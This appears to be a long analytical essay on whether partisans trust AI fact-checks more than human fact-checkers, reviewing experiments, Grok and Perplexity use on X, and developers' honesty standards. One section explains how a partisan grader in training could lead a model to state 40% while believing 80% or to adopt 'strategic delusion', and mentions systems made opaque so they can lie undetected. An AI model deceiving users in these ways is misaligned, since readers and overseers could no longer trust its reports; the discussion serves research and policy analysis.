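| Nothing | 57% |
| The rumour | 46% |
| The rumour and a non-partisan correction | 60% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 60% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 69% |

The Republican's correction worked best among both Republicans and Democrats. If people simply followed their own party's politicians, Democrats should have responded more to Blumenauer. But the nine-point difference between the two politicians could be due to chance, and among all respondents, including the inattentive, it was only four points. When Berinsky asked again about a week later, the groups no longer differed reliably.

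Isakson had two advantages with Republicans. He was one of them, and he was speaking against his party's interest. De Cruz cites a study of Mormon students that is relevant to the first. Students whose biology professor was openly religious finished the course with fewer creationist beliefs than students whose professor wasn't. But the religious professor also explained that Mormon doctrine takes no position on evolution, so he gave the students information as well as reassurance.

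Levy's argument suggests a limit to this method. If accepting a claim marks a person as being on the other side, a politician who accepts it may lose the standing that made him convincing. Some Republicans could have concluded from Isakson's statement that he wasn't really a Republican.

Events can also settle a dispute without anyone having to trust the judge. A forecast about who will be president in January will turn out true or false, so researchers can use bets on future events to test sincerity. But an event settles a dispute only if both sides agree beforehand on what it would prove. Simpson and Handfield think followers should stop trusting a cult leader who predicts the end of the world and finds an excuse when the date passes. Levy agrees that people should be critical, but he rejects a rule of discounting any expert who seems to be making excuses. Climate sceptics accuse scientists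 of making excuses when they now speak of "climate change" instead of "global warming". A listener who can't tell an excuse from a legitimate revision still has to rely on someone's word.

### Public claims without an independent check

Many of the most disputed claims allow only weak versions of these checks, or none. No one can directly observe national figures such as the crime rate or the number of unemployed, and a person's own street is a poor sample. Even a bet on next month's unemployment rate depends on the agency that publishes it. Claims about rare harms, such as a vaccine's side effects, require records of far more people than any one person knows. Claims about causes, such as whether a gun law reduced murders, require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which no one can observe. For secret acts and private intentions, outsiders depend on what the people involved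 choose to disclose.

The claim that fraud decided the 2020 election is a particularly hard case, because a voter can watch the count at one polling station but not at thousands. The inauguration settled who became president, but not whether he had won fairly. On a claim like this, a person who distrusts election officials, courts and the press cannot accept the fact while rejecting every judge, so he cannot separate the dispute over who may declare the fact from the dispute over the fact itself.

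Voters who trust no fact-checker can still be persuaded by someone who has something to lose by testifying, such as an official who certifies the other party's victory. This works only if the voters hear about it and still consider the official one of their own.

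## Do people accept from a machine a verdict they refuse from a fact-checker?

Some people reject fact-checkers because they suspect them of working for the other party. A machine belongs to no party, so these people might accept the same verdict from an AI system. A chatbot that answers users' questions also avoids the complaint that fact-checkers pick on one side's claims, because users choose which claims to ask about. In experiments, people of both parties change their minds when a chatbot gives a verdict, even if the chatbot leans towards the other party. But it is less clear that a machine persuades people who distrust fact-checkers better than a fact-checker does, and a chatbot persuades people less once they hear that it favours the other party.

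### The same job under a machine's name

The simplest test is to change only who gets the credit for a fact-check. In an online experiment published in 2023, 645 people judged the credibility of fact-checks credited to human experts, to AI, to a crowd, or to experts and AI together. People's politics affected how credible they found the fact-checks credited to human experts. Crediting AI or a crowd instead significantly reduced this bias.

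The AI label did not make fact-checks more credible overall, though. Credibility averaged 3.89 for AI and 3.86 for human experts, a difference that could be chance. If the average stays the same while the partisan difference shrinks, the AI label probably lowers credibility among people who like a verdict about as much as it raises it among people who don't. The partisan bias also remained when the label credited experts and AI together. Chatbots that check facts often cite human fact-checkers, so people may not see them as neutral either.

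In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury report three experiments with 3,978 people that measured belief, which is distinct from credibility. Fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones even when they knew that AI had written or retrieved the fact-check. This held for people who had no favourable opinion of AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans who knew of AI's role also saw less political bias in the fact-check. A machine's involvement can therefore sometimes weaken the complaint that fact-checkers are biased, but a fact-check can look fairer to Republicans without convincing more of them.

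An experiment by Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher suggests otherwise. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, they showed 370 social media users in the United States and Britain news posts with an AI fact-check, a human fact-check or none. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source. Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans because humans are familiar and predictable. If conservatives objected mainly to human fact-checkers' partisanship, they should have been the group that responded more to AI.

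Chae and Tewksbury's sample was more than ten times as large. Shan and colleagues split 370 people by country and by politics, which left groups so small that a modest preference for AI among conservatives could easily go unnoticed. They also used news from 2020 and 2022, mostly before the release of ChatGPT, when few participants would have had an AI system explain anything to them. But they measured belief in the news itself, which is closer to the question here than credibility or perceived bias. The results may not conflict, because a conservative could think that the AI is less biased than PolitiFact and still believe the post as much as before.

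More recent evidence about Republicans is more favourable to AI fact-checks. Hegemann set out to recruit 2,000 of them for a preregistered experiment in September 2025, and the LSE USAPP blog (2025) presented AI fact-checks as possibly the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation. Engagement means responses such as sharing, so some of them may have believed a post without engaging with it. Horne had also found that a label from an AI tool worked better than other labels on people who distrust news organisations.

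Yet when Martel and colleagues asked people to imagine disagreeing with a decision, respondents rated an algorithm as far less legitimate than fact-checkers. People may see a machine as less partisan than a journalist but still not want it to make the final decision.

### Chatbots with politics

In all these experiments the machine was supposed to be neutral. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) instead tested two chatbots with opposite politics. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. The researchers told one to reflect left-wing principles and limited its web searches to left-leaning news outlets. They told the other to reflect right-wing principles and limited it to right-leaning outlets. Each chatbot had to open with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", give its reasons in under 300 words and cite at least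 three sources, including one or two fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.

In the first study, 412 American adults rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were true, and four favoured each party. Participants then questioned one chatbot about four headlines and the other about the remaining four, and rated each headline again. They saw lists of the outlets each chatbot used (The Guardian and MSNBC for one, Fox News and Breitbart for the other), and most worked out which way the chatbots leaned without being told outright. In the second study, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines.

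| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, chatbots assigned | Change in trust, chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot says "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot says "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

In the first two rows, trust moved in the right direction whether or not the chatbot shared the user's politics, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes machines can settle facts across party lines. In the third row, however, a wrong verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a right one raised it. Users could see the chatbot's reasons and sources and ask as many questions as they liked, but this evidently did not protect them from its mistakes. Even a verdict of "Unverifiable" usually lowered trust, although in the second study it slightly raised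 trust in true headlines.

The left-wing chatbot judged about nine headlines in ten correctly. The right-wing one was correct on 85–91% of false headlines and 80–86% of true ones. But the researchers had designed both for checking facts and steered them towards professional fact-checks, and a general-purpose chatbot may do worse. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT that called only 15% of true headlines true. Its fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks did. That version could not search the web, and participants saw only screenshots of its answers.

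The instruction to cite fact-checkers also complicates the comparison between machine and human. All the false headlines used by He and colleagues, and 38% of the true ones, came from fact-checking organisations. So when conservatives accepted that a headline was false, the chatbot had often found the verdict on a site like Snopes. They might have refused the same verdict from Snopes itself, but they might also have been ready to accept it, as many of the distrustful people in Martel and Rand's experiments were. We can't tell which, because the studies had no group that received the same answers from a human.

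### Where political distance still mattered

He and colleagues measured political distance on seven-point scales. A user's distance from the chatbot was the gap between her own politics and the politics she attributed to it. Her distance from a headline was the gap between her politics and the side that a separate panel of raters thought the headline favoured.

For false headlines, distance from the chatbot made no detectable difference. For true headlines in the first study, it mattered when the headline was distant too. According to the researchers' regression, each extra point of distance from the chatbot changed the gain in trust by

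0.099 − 0.051*d*,

where *d* is the user's distance from the headline. When *d* is 1, the change is +0.05, which is close to nothing. When *d* is 4, it is about −0.1, so a chatbot four points away from the user would raise her trust by about 0.4 points less than one that shared her politics. The straight line is only an approximation. Chatbots that users saw as moderately close did best on distant headlines, and for closer headlines the differences between chatbots could be chance.

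Suppose a conservative reads a true headline that makes Democrats look good, and a chatbot she considers liberal confirms it. She has reason to give this answer less weight than the same answer from a moderate chatbot, like the listener who discounts a biased judge. By the same reasoning, she should doubt a liberal chatbot that calls a pro-conservative headline false, but He and colleagues found no sign of that. Similarly, the Blue and Red fact-checkers had both lowered belief in stories that suited the reader's own side.

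The sources a chatbot cites can affect readers in the same way as its own politics. *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking* (Zhu, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment with 682 Americans that varied which sources an AI cited when it debunked a partisan story. Citing a source from the reader's own side helped when the story suited that side. Readers' opinions of the verdict and of the AI still depended on whether they had wanted the story to be true, so the AI met the same resentment as fact-checkers.

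People who can choose their chatbot may avoid unwelcome verdicts altogether. In He and colleagues' second study, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-wing chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. Most moderates also chose the left-wing one. More than a third of conservatives therefore chose the other side's chatbot, compared with about one in nine liberals, which would be surprising if only conservatives cared where a verdict came from.

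### When someone says the machine is biased

Participants in those studies had to infer the chatbots' politics. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told people directly. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that immigrants take jobs from citizens one for one. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and to stay truthful.

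Before the conversation, one group read no message and another read that AI has biases which its makers try to correct. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The stronger version of this warning also discussed the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician the reader would dislike (Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

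| What people saw first | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| Warning that ChatGPT favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with Altman's politics and photograph | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of people who abandoned their belief entirely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read that warning stayed engaged, writing and arguing more.

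Martel and Rand could only compare people who already distrusted fact-checkers with people who didn't, and those groups differ in many other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison used randomly assigned warnings to create distrust, so the warnings must have caused the difference they found. Their experiment is the clearest evidence in this area that an objection to who is judging a claim can turn into disagreement about the claim itself. The effect was limited, though, since nearly three-quarters of the persuasion remained. Democrats and Republicans did not differ reliably in how they responded to the warnings.

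One reservation is that several of the six beliefs are broad. A person who resists the economists' view of "Buy American" policies may be weighing things other than national wealth, and that claim is broader than a count of closed libraries. The warning may also have been good evidence, since learning that a source's information comes mainly from one side is a reason to believe it less.

Outside the laboratory, politicians already warn that AI is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have pointed to racial and other biases in AI systems. Molloy (2026) reports in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Vice President JD Vance says the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Because that complaint is about the builders,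 it undermines the main attraction of a machine, that no partisan human was doing the judging.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in how popular models discussed contentious subjects. Users trusted the models more when a prompt made their answers more neutral. Like Pew's question about fact-checkers, the study measures only perceived bias.

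### What people say about AI verdicts

Americans tell pollsters that they give little weight to a machine's verdict. In a 2026 survey, AP-NORC asked how likely people were to consider information factual if "an AI bot or agent" had verified it. Only 9% said extremely or very likely, and 66% said not too likely or not at all likely. AI verification ranked last of the twelve characteristics AP-NORC asked about.

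| Characteristic | Extremely or very likely | Moderately likely | Not too or not at all likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists have verified it | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Federal agencies have verified it | 19% | 44% | 35% |
| The media have verified it | 17% | 39% | 42% |
| Most people think it is true | 11% | 37% | 51% |
| An AI bot or agent has verified it | 9% | 24% | 66% |

Two-thirds of adults say, in effect, that they would disregard an AI's verdict. But in the experiments, people of all political views shifted their ratings by most of a point on a five-point scale when a chatbot told them a headline was true. The survey answers and the experiments differ in several ways that could explain the discrepancy.

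The poll asked about approval given without an explanation, whereas He and colleagues' chatbots gave reasons and sources. People may be persuaded by a chatbot's argument without giving the chatbot credit. The researchers also required participants to consult a chatbot, which people can ignore in ordinary life. Only 4% told AP-NORC that they would first check news about the midterm elections with a chatbot, compared with 37% for an internet search. Participants may also have wanted to please the researchers, who had just shown them a verdict and asked them for a second rating. And people are poor judges of what influences them, as the distrustful readers of fact-checkers' labels had already shown.

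The wording probably matters as well. AP-NORC also asked how often various things are based on factual information, and 16% said always or often for chatbots' answers, compared with 18% for media reporting. So people seem to rate chatbots about as highly as journalists for accuracy, but are much less willing to treat a chatbot's verification as proof. That looks like a judgment about who is entitled to declare facts, although the two questions differ in other ways too.

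The share of adults who were at least somewhat confident that information from AI is reliable and factual rose from 35% in 2024 to 50% in 2026. These figures cover all adults, so they don't show whether people who distrust fact-checkers think any better of AI.

### Grok or Perplexity

Many people on X ask chatbots whether a post is true. They can tag Grok, the platform's own chatbot, made by Elon Musk's AI company, or Perplexity, an AI search service, and get a public reply. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 fact-checking requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots.

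Speed is part of Grok's appeal. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok typically replied in about a minute. Only 3.3% of the posts in their final sample ever displayed a Community Note, and the typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first request. Some users may be giving up on notes as a result. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimate that Grok's arrival led people to write and rate fewer notes.

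Users seem to accept much of this on Grok's authority. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Some users also want something other than information. The researchers' software classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok just to mock the person who wrote the post.

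Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Rand put the difference at 59% for Grok and 16% for Perplexity.

How much the choice of referee matters depends on how often the referees disagree. On posts that both chatbots rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. On the remaining third or so, their ratings differed more mildly. Leaving out these milder differences, the chatbots agreed on 52.6 / (52.6 + 13.6) ≈ 79% of posts. Wack and Warren found similar agreement in newer data. They gave Perplexity's search model several hundred posts that Grok had judged. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

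The chatbots contradicted each other on about one post in seven, far more often than Lee and colleagues found PolitiFact and Snopes doing. But the comparison is unfair to the chatbots, because fact-checkers choose claims they expect to be able to settle, while chatbots answer whatever people ask. Half of what people ask about may well be true. Grok called 51.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample true, counting only those on which it gave a clear verdict, whereas PolitiFact seldom rates a claim true.

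Professional fact-checkers also disagree when somebody else picks the posts. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The Grok account on X agreed with them 54.5% of the time, Perplexity 57.7%, and a version of Grok accessed through its API 64%. A later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, expanded the sample to 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of them, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%. So on posts that users question, replacing one fact-checker with Grok would change the verdict only slightly more often than replacing one fact-checker with another.

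Usage alone doesn't prove that people choose a machine for its politics, since Grok is built into X and Republicans there may be more used to it. Renault and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks from the chatbots, sometimes with the chatbot's name. The fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do in similar studies. But when people knew a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

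This is almost purely a dispute over authority, because the name made the difference. It arose within a few months of Grok starting to check claims in public, so people had no long history of verdicts to resent. But they did know that Musk owned it. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe him as an ally of Trump, and he has complained of left-wing bias in other companies' AI.

Grok's answers didn't fit that reputation well. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the researchers behind the Stanford study, reports that Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing among the major models released by late summer 2025. Grok would have been an odd choice for Republicans if they had picked their referee by its answers. However, the ratings covered political opinions more than facts, and companies often revise their models.

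By October 2026 Grok's answers had apparently shifted. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, describes a study of nearly 500 midterm races in which the research studio Convovo made models name one candidate to vote for. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used developer access and a prompt that forbade hedging, and the ordinary apps refused to answer. These were also recommendations rather than verdicts on facts, and two models could back opposite candidates in every race and still agree on the unemployment rate. But voters who hear about such results will have a new reason to call the other side's machine biased, whether or not it gets its facts right.

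For now, Republicans who prefer Grok to PolitiFact do not get verdicts that favour their party. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts inaccurate when they came from Republican accounts, as fact-checkers and Community Notes had done. This agreement is not fully independent, since the chatbots can find fact-checks on the web. Still, if Republicans accept these verdicts from Grok, they were objecting mostly to PolitiFact itself, whereas turning against Grok too would suggest that they probably objected to the verdicts. Wack and Warren could see what users asked and what Grok replied, but not whether anyone believed the replies.

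## Can an honest AI report facts without claiming the authority to settle them?

If Republicans and Democrats keep choosing different chatbots, one that both parties considered honest would be very valuable. Some people think honesty is also easier to agree on than good values. They argue that voters will always disagree about abortion and taxes, but the number of libraries a city closed doesn't depend on anyone's politics. They conclude that a company could train an AI system to be honest without taking a side, but couldn't do the same when training it to be good.

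Parts of this argument appear in several documents, though none makes it in full. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) suggests that truthfulness may be "a clearer and narrower objective than alignment", where alignment means building AI systems that are motivated to help people achieve their goals. It doesn't claim that facts are free of values. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* objects to aiming for good values because, if OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, also treats facts and values differently. It says Claude should "basically never" lie, but should by default keep its opinions on subjects like abortion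 to itself.

Fact-checkers look like a counterexample. They deal in facts, and 70% of Republicans still told Pew in 2019 that they favour one side.

### What the fights over fact-checkers prove

Calling facts "less contested" could mean that they don't depend on anyone's values, or that people disagree about them less. Surveys can't refute the first claim, because if a city closed four libraries, it closed four even if every voter says five. Fights over fact-checkers can be evidence only against the second claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the fights are about.

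If these disputes are about authority, most people who reject PolitiFact resemble the mother who knew that her son had lied. They already accept the facts, so they have no reason to object to a chatbot reporting them. They would object only if someone gave the chatbot the power to rule on other people's posts. So the counterexample would apply to any body that enforces the truth, but not to honest reporting.

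If the disputes are about the facts themselves, an honest system will keep telling many people things they sincerely think are false. They will conclude that it is biased, because people judge a source partly by whether they agree with it. The system's maker can say it took no side, but half of its customers may not believe that.

Most of the partisan gap in Graham's 44 studies seemed sincere, so an honest system would contradict some people in both parties. On a few claims, such as the stolen election, it would contradict a large share of one party. Facts could still be less contested than values, as the argument requires, but Graham's studies didn't measure values on the same scale, so they can't show whether this is true.

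### Matching beliefs or matching the world

Evans and colleagues, most of them researchers at Oxford, are the source of a distinction between honesty and truthfulness in AI that matters a good deal here. Evans and colleagues define three properties a system can have. For every statement *S*:

- Honest: if the system states *S*, it believes *S*.
- Undeluded: if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.
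- Truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. In these terms, Jim Joyce was honest but deluded when he made his mistaken call. A system that never states anything also counts as honest and truthful, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for usefulness too.

We can check whether an AI system is honest by comparing what it states with what it believes, without deciding whether the statement is true. A Republican and a Democrat who disagree about whether crime rose could still agree that a chatbot had told them what it believed. It therefore seems that people can judge an AI's honesty without settling who may declare facts.

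Evans and colleagues nevertheless think that enforcing honesty alone would be a mistake. It is unclear what it means for some AI systems to believe anything, and a developer could make a system's workings hard to interpret so that it could lie undetected. They also give the example of a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false. She hasn't lied, but the company has misled the public. Similarly, an AI system with many parts could mislead people even if no single part states anything it disbelieves.

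"Truthful AI" proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. The motive behind the statement doesn't matter. Certifiers could test systems before release, and adjudicators could rule on complaints afterwards.

Some body would still have to judge whether an AI's statements are true, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture it and use it for propaganda or censorship. Even without capture, its rulings could become an official truth that nobody dares to revise. Their safeguards include publishing the reasoning behind rulings, hearing evidence from the AI's developer, marking many rulings as provisional and penalising only egregious untruths. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that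 almost every scientist disagrees.

These safeguards would limit the damage from a bad ruling, but they wouldn't persuade everyone that the adjudicators should be ruling. Evans and colleagues generally consider a question settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. A voter who distrusts universities will ask who counts as having investigated thoroughly. Climate change is settled by this standard, but the conservatives Levy writes about would say that the adjudicators had consulted the wrong people.

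A regulator has to choose between enforcing honesty, which requires finding out what a system believes, and enforcing truthfulness, which requires someone to decide what is true. A developer who only wants to build an honest system doesn't need an official to do either, but may still be relying on other people's judgments about what is true.

### The verdicts that go into training

Developers train a system partly by rewarding some answers over others, so someone has to decide which answers to reward. Evans and colleagues list methods for making systems more truthful, including training on texts that people have selected for accuracy, rewarding answers that human raters judge true, and retrieving facts from trusted sources. Each of these methods relies on someone's judgment about what is true or which sources to trust, made before the system answers any users.

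A small calculation shows what this can do. Suppose a system states a probability *q* that a claim is true, and a grader then marks the claim as true (1) or false (0). The penalty is the square of the difference between the mark and *q*. If the chance of a "true" mark is *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. When the mark depends on an event, such as whether it rained, this rule rewards a system for stating exactly how likely it thinks the event is.

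But a partisan grader changes the result. Suppose he marks every false claim correctly but marks half of the true claims that embarrass his party as false. If the evidence makes an embarrassing claim 80% likely to be true, the chance that he marks it true is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the system does best by answering 40%.

A system trained in this way might still believe 80% while stating 40%, which would be dishonest. Or it might come to believe 40%, which would make it honest but wrong. Evans and colleagues call this outcome "strategic delusion", and a test that only compared statements with beliefs would not detect it.

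The best reply is that developers can choose to grade a system on questions whose answers both parties accept, such as sums, the contents of a document, or forecasts that events have since settled. A system that learned to weigh evidence on those questions might also weigh it well on disputed ones, without being told what to conclude about election fraud. Levy's point about people also applies, since everyone learns most facts from others, and being taught doesn't give a person who reports facts the authority to settle them.

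This answers part of the objection. But whether good habits on undisputed questions carry over to disputed ones is also a factual question, and nobody can test it on a claim like the stolen election without first deciding which answer is right. Systems also learn from human writing, which contains verdicts and mistakes that no grader chose. Evans and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, repeated common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A developer can't remove every verdict from this writing, but it can publish who graded the answers and what instructions the graders had.

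### When a billion people ask the same system

An AI system with a billion users may in effect settle questions of fact even if it never claims the authority to do so. Suppose ten million people want to know whether a claim is true. If each asks a different friend, and the friends are right 90% of the time independently of one another, about nine million people get the right answer. The other million can discover their mistake by comparing answers with other people. If all ten million ask one system that is right about 90% of claims, they will usually all get the right answer. When the system is wrong, they will all get the same wrong answer, and comparing answers will reassure them instead of revealing the mistake.

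Anthropic warns in Claude's constitution that, because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. Claude may still call a claim false, but Anthropic wants it to favour helping people weigh evidence for themselves and to avoid "a homogenization of views".

Searle's account of umpires suggests that a chatbot's answer, like a rating on PolitiFact's own website, is only an assertion until someone attaches consequences to it. If a platform demoted every post that its chatbot called false, the platform would make the chatbot a judge. People who objected could demand an appeals process or an end to the penalty, and the chatbot could go on answering questions as before.

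An honest AI can report facts without claiming any formal power to settle them, but its answers may still settle arguments through influence. An umpire's call ends an argument because the rules of baseball make it final, but an argument on X can also end because everyone present treats Grok's answer as final. Developers can't prevent that, but they can make answers easier to challenge. Users can question a conversational system, which they can't do with a printed verdict. Evans and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change the user's mind. A system that cherry-picked its evidence would then have to admit it or state a plain falsehood, which is easier to catch. This helps only users who think to ask, which presumably excludes those who treat the answer as final.

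### Choosing whom to believe

A system that searches the web can't simply defer to its sources, because they disagree. Suppose a user asks how many libraries a city closed. The council's page gives four, a union's page gives five, and a local newspaper's headline reads "half". The system has to decide which page to believe, or at least which to put first. Anthropic says it may give Claude guidance on how to "evaluate and weight search results with differing levels of reliability", and whoever writes that guidance is ranking authorities.

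Any attempt to punish falsehoods would involve the same ranking. According to Evans and colleagues, a system isn't negligent if it repeats a false statement from a source it had good reason to trust. An adjudicator would therefore have to rule on the source as well as the claim.

One can reply that weighing a source is different from deferring to it. How often the council's figures have been right is a factual question, and a system can help answer it by looking at cases that were easy to check. It can also detect that the newspaper copied its number from the union, so the two pages are one source. If the system shows this reasoning, a reader who thinks the council lies about closures can point out what it missed. Most of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren collected didn't even name a source.

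A good record on easy questions may not carry over to political ones. A health agency could report births accurately for decades and still give in to pressure about vaccines. To detect that, an AI system would have to rely on some other source, and people who prefer the agency will think the system chose the wrong one. Human readers also need some standard they trust from the start, but a popular system's standard affects everyone who asks it, not just one reader.

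### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution lists "truthful" among the parts of honesty, but defines it as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true. Evans and colleagues would call this honesty rather than truthfulness. Meeting this standard doesn't require an outside judge of the facts, though it does require Claude to have good beliefs.

Under the constitution, Claude should also be "calibrated", meaning that its confidence should fit the evidence, even where the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". A chatbot that repeated official advice would have changed its answers when the CDC shortened its childhood vaccine schedule, and might have to change them back under another president. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude should change its view of the vaccines only if the evidence changes.

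That protects users from an agency that has gone wrong, but it leaves Claude to decide when one has. A Republican who trusts the CDC's new leaders might reasonably ask what entitles a company in California to overrule them. Anthropic's answer, as far as it has one, is that Claude should offer balanced perspectives and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, but must not be vague to avoid controversy, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice". Claude can meet both demands easily when it is blunt about a count of libraries or stays quiet on the morality of abortion. It is harder to meet both with a claim like "gun control works", because Claude first has to judge how much of the claim is factual.

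OpenAI published a new version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists honesty and transparency as one of five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. These are facts about the model, so this value too is closer to honesty than to truthfulness as Evans and colleagues use the words.

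The new Spec makes objectivity the default on disputed questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can take a side when asked. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, adds that both users and developers may ask, but that the model shouldn't guess what view a user would like. This rules out pleasing everyone by telling Republicans and Democrats different things. But it allows a developer to request a partisan chatbot, like the two that He and colleagues built. Anthropic also allows one-sided writing, such as a persuasive essay, when both parties know that it isn't Claude's own view. It forbids businesses that build on Claude from having it give users false information that could deceive them.

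The Spec defers to people's judgment most explicitly when it discusses what they want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone really wants. The model should instead raise considerations the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. The passage is about goals, but a model could handle contested facts similarly, by presenting evidence and letting the user conclude. This is hard because choosing which considerations to raise can determine what the user concludes. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. Constantin quotes OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

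### A government standard for truth

The American government has gone further than either company by requiring truthfulness in its contracts. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the developer followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

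Most people could accept the truth-seeking principle as worded, but applying it causes trouble, as the order's preamble already shows. The preamble declares that diversity, equity and inclusion, or DEI, "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes", and it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI in AI. Marietta and Barker found that Americans' views on how common racism is follow their values. The order seems to have answered that question before any agency has tested a model.

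The examples in Trump's executive order on "woke" AI are of different kinds. One AI model drew Vikings and America's founders with the wrong race or sex, a plain error of fact. Another told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is a value judgment, however strange. When Trump signed the order, he said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A Democrat who heard that would have little reason to expect the government to judge facts neutrally.

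The procurement guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is milder. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality one. Agencies must at least request an acceptable use policy from a vendor, a summary of how the model works and performs, user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may ask for more, including bias test results and features that make a model cite its sources. They may also ask how the developer instructed the model to respond when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". The guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

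Agencies must write the principles into new contracts and should make the requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor must then pay for removing the model. The agency that bought the model decides whether the model complied, and OMB creates no independent body to rule on whether a disputed output was false.

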